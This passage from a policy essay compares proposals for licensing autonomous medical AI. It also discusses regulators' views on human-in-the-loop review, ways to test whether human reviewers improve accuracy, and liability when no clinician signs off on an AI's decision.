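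To get a full licence, the company has to meet benchmarks that the director sets. These benchmarks must ensure that its AI performs at least as well as a reasonably prudent clinician in the same specialty. The director would have trouble setting a much higher standard, because any benchmark that creates a significant new barrier to entering the market needs the votes of six of the nine members of an advisory board, along with written findings that it is the least restrictive way to deal with a risk to patients. Four members could block it, and four of the seats go to experts in fields such as health technology, AI and patient safety.

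The bill also presumes that AI services are authorised unless someone identifies a specific risk backed by data. This reverses the burden of proof in the argument for a threshold, which would require an AI system to pass testing before it could replace human review.

Companies must report their results every year, and the director can suspend a licence if those results get worse or revoke it if care falls below the required standard. If the state misses its deadline for deciding on an application, the company gets an automatic licence, but this is less alarming than it first appears because in this version the licence lasts at most 90 days. The requirement to keep a record of every version of the AI for two years is weaker, because it exempts components the company cannot access, such as another company's language model. If that model changed and began recommending different drugs, auditors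 might be unable to work out why.

| Proposal | What a developer must show | To whom | Supervision beforehand | How approval ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bressman and colleagues | Competence at each function, with no pass mark given | Federal licensing board and the FDA | "Residency" at an accredited health system | Boards suspend or revoke it |
| Bergman and colleagues | At least the median human exam score, then adequate work with patients | New federal office | Clinicians review a set number of cases | It expires unless renewed |
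| Cicero Institute | Performance at least equal to a prudent clinician's | Director of a state agency | Provisional licence, with physician review optional | The director suspends or revokes it |
| Healthy Technology Act | FDA authorisation and state permission | The FDA and the state | None specified | The FDA or the state withdraws permission |

None of the four requires exceptional performance. Leaving the number to a specialist body can still produce a demanding threshold, as it did when British aviation officials set the target for automatic landing. But legislators who wanted a very high threshold would have to tell that body to set it above human performance, and specify roughly by how much and for which errors.

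### Doctors and financial regulators

The American Medical Association holds that physicians must stay in the loop, which would rule out full autonomy under any of these schemes. If it allows no exceptions, no test result could justify removing the physician. Its case would be stronger if it said what evidence would change its position, especially since its members' jobs are at stake. Its doubt that an exam measures everything a doctor does is better founded, and applies directly to a licence based on exam scores.

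Some financial regulators are more willing to question human review. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in a June 2026 speech that relying on a human in the loop for everything AI agents do is "unlikely to be realistic" (Seers, 2026, for Reuters). The speech, published as Breeden (2026), *Agents of change*, covered agents in cyber security, markets and payments. She added that "more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks may be needed" (quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon). A month earlier, Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that executives at the Bank and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial authorities, thought retaining overall accountability was more important than keeping a human in the loop.

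Breeden's objection is that people cannot realistically check everything, not that their checks make decisions worse. This is a reason to find another safeguard, but not necessarily an accuracy threshold. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a similar point from members of the Bank's advisory group on AI, who noted that keeping a human in the loop may become harder as firms adopt agents. Some firms have come closer to asking for a threshold. The Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants wanted risk management to rely more on testing, monitoring and limits on what AI systems can do.

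The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a non-binding consultation document, suggests that human approval of every decision may suit cases where accuracy matters more than speed, such as approving a health insurance claim. This assumes that approval improves accuracy, which critics of mandatory review dispute. For AI agents, the document also suggests narrower controls, such as requiring approval only for payments above a certain value. A bank that adopted this rule would have its reviewers check only the payments where a mistake could lose the most money.

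### Requiring proof that review works

The Financial Stability Board also wants institutions to assess whether their reviewers are effective. This includes investigating reviewers who approve everything and those who override an agent so often that either the reviewer or the agent seems to be at fault. Regulators could go further by keeping human review as the default but requiring organisations to show that it does some good.

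Langer and colleagues compare two ways of checking whether human review works. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm that the reviewer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. Alternatively, researchers could run an experiment, watching reviewers at work and measuring how often they notice bad outputs and override them correctly. The checklist is cheap, but an organisation could pass it with a reviewer who never catches anything. The experiment measures how well reviewers perform, but it requires specialist staff, may not apply to other workplaces, and might need repeating whenever the software or the reviewers change. Langer and colleagues favour a middle ground, such as running an experiment only when the checklist is inconclusive.

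A reviewer could easily pass the checklist and still make decisions worse. Suppose a benefits office has software that is 99% accurate. The office slips 200 wrong decisions into an official's queue, and he corrects 120 of them. He also wrongly changes 50 of 5,000 correct decisions. His correction rate is 60% and his false override rate is 1%, a ratio of 60, but he needs a ratio above 99 to improve on this software. With his review, accuracy falls to about 98.6%.

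Planted errors may make a reviewer look better than he usually is, because he sees more mistakes than usual and may stay more alert. Airports partly avoid this by making the practice permanent. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives the example of security staff watching X-ray screens, who see fictional threats at unpredictable moments and immediately learn whether they missed one. A benefits office could do the same, as long as it removed the planted decisions before any claimant received one.

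The EDPS recommends regular external audits of reviewers as well as of software. One such audit looked at VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, and found that police officers followed its recommendations 95% of the time. The officers could have been following the recommendations without thinking, or the recommendations could usually have been good. To find out which, auditors would have to examine what happened when officers departed from the recommendations and how often they followed ones that were wrong.

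Audits could also test whether reviewers protect people from discrimination, one of the main reasons for having them. The European Commission's research service ran an experiment with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received advice from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. According to the EDPS, the professionals were no more likely to follow the fair advice than the unfair advice, and they tended to put their company's interests first. A regulator could not rely on these reviewers to make an unfair system fair.

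If the official at the benefits office failed his test, the office could retrain him or let him change decisions only on narrow grounds, then test him again before deciding whether to remove him. If he kept failing and the software had passed its own demanding test, the office would need a reason other than accuracy to keep him, such as claimants' right to be heard.

Often there will be no good evidence about either the reviewer or the software, so the outcome will depend on who has the burden of proof. If human review is the default, an untested reviewer stays, while under the Cicero Institute's presumption a service can go ahead until someone documents a risk. Testing reviewers is usually quicker than testing the software, because an organisation can do it without first letting the software act alone.

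### Liability when nobody signs

When a doctor signs a harmful prescription, the patient can sue the doctor or the doctor's employer. If nobody signs it, the patient needs someone else to hold liable. According to Penn LDI's summary, the plan by Bressman and colleagues would make the supervising clinician and institution liable while the AI had a restricted licence or performed riskier functions, and would shift liability to the developer as the AI became more autonomous.

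The Cicero Institute's bill would treat the licensed company as a healthcare provider and hold it responsible for its AI. The company would have to name a medical director, who would not automatically be liable for what the AI did. It would also need malpractice insurance; the bill's example is $1 million per incident and $3 million in total. If one fault injured 1,000 patients, $3 million would come to $3,000 each. But companies would have to take the number of patients into account, so a regulator could demand much more coverage. Patients would have less protection during the provisional period, when regulators know least about the software, because the bill caps compensation for pain and other non-financial harm unless the company was grossly negligent or worse.

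The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but she generally has to show that the product was defective and that the defect harmed her. Courts can presume either point if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove and her claim is likely to be right.

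People harmed by a good system may find it harder to get compensation. Suppose the clinic's software makes half as many serious mistakes as its doctors. The software's maker could argue that it took reasonable care and that software safer than a doctor isn't defective. If a court agreed, a patient harmed by a bad prescription from the software might get nothing, although she could have won against a doctor who made the same mistake. Lawmakers could instead create a fund that pays injured patients regardless of fault. If the software permanently injured 1 patient in 100,000 and the average payment were $1 million, the fund would cost about $10 for each patient treated.

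Finance already has a way to hold people responsible without making them approve each decision. In October 2026 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority told firms that senior managers should be personally responsible for AI systems, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The regulator still wants human oversight. Like the named official at the benefits office, a senior manager can answer for how a system is run but not for every mistake it makes.

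Liability rules can also keep useless review in place. If a developer is liable only when its AI acts alone, it can protect itself by having clinicians sign everything, even if they add nothing. Lawmakers could remove that incentive by making the developer liable for the AI's wrong recommendations whether or not anyone signs them, and clinicians liable only for the changes they make. Clinicians would then be more reluctant to override the AI, which would prevent some harmful overrides but also some that patients need.
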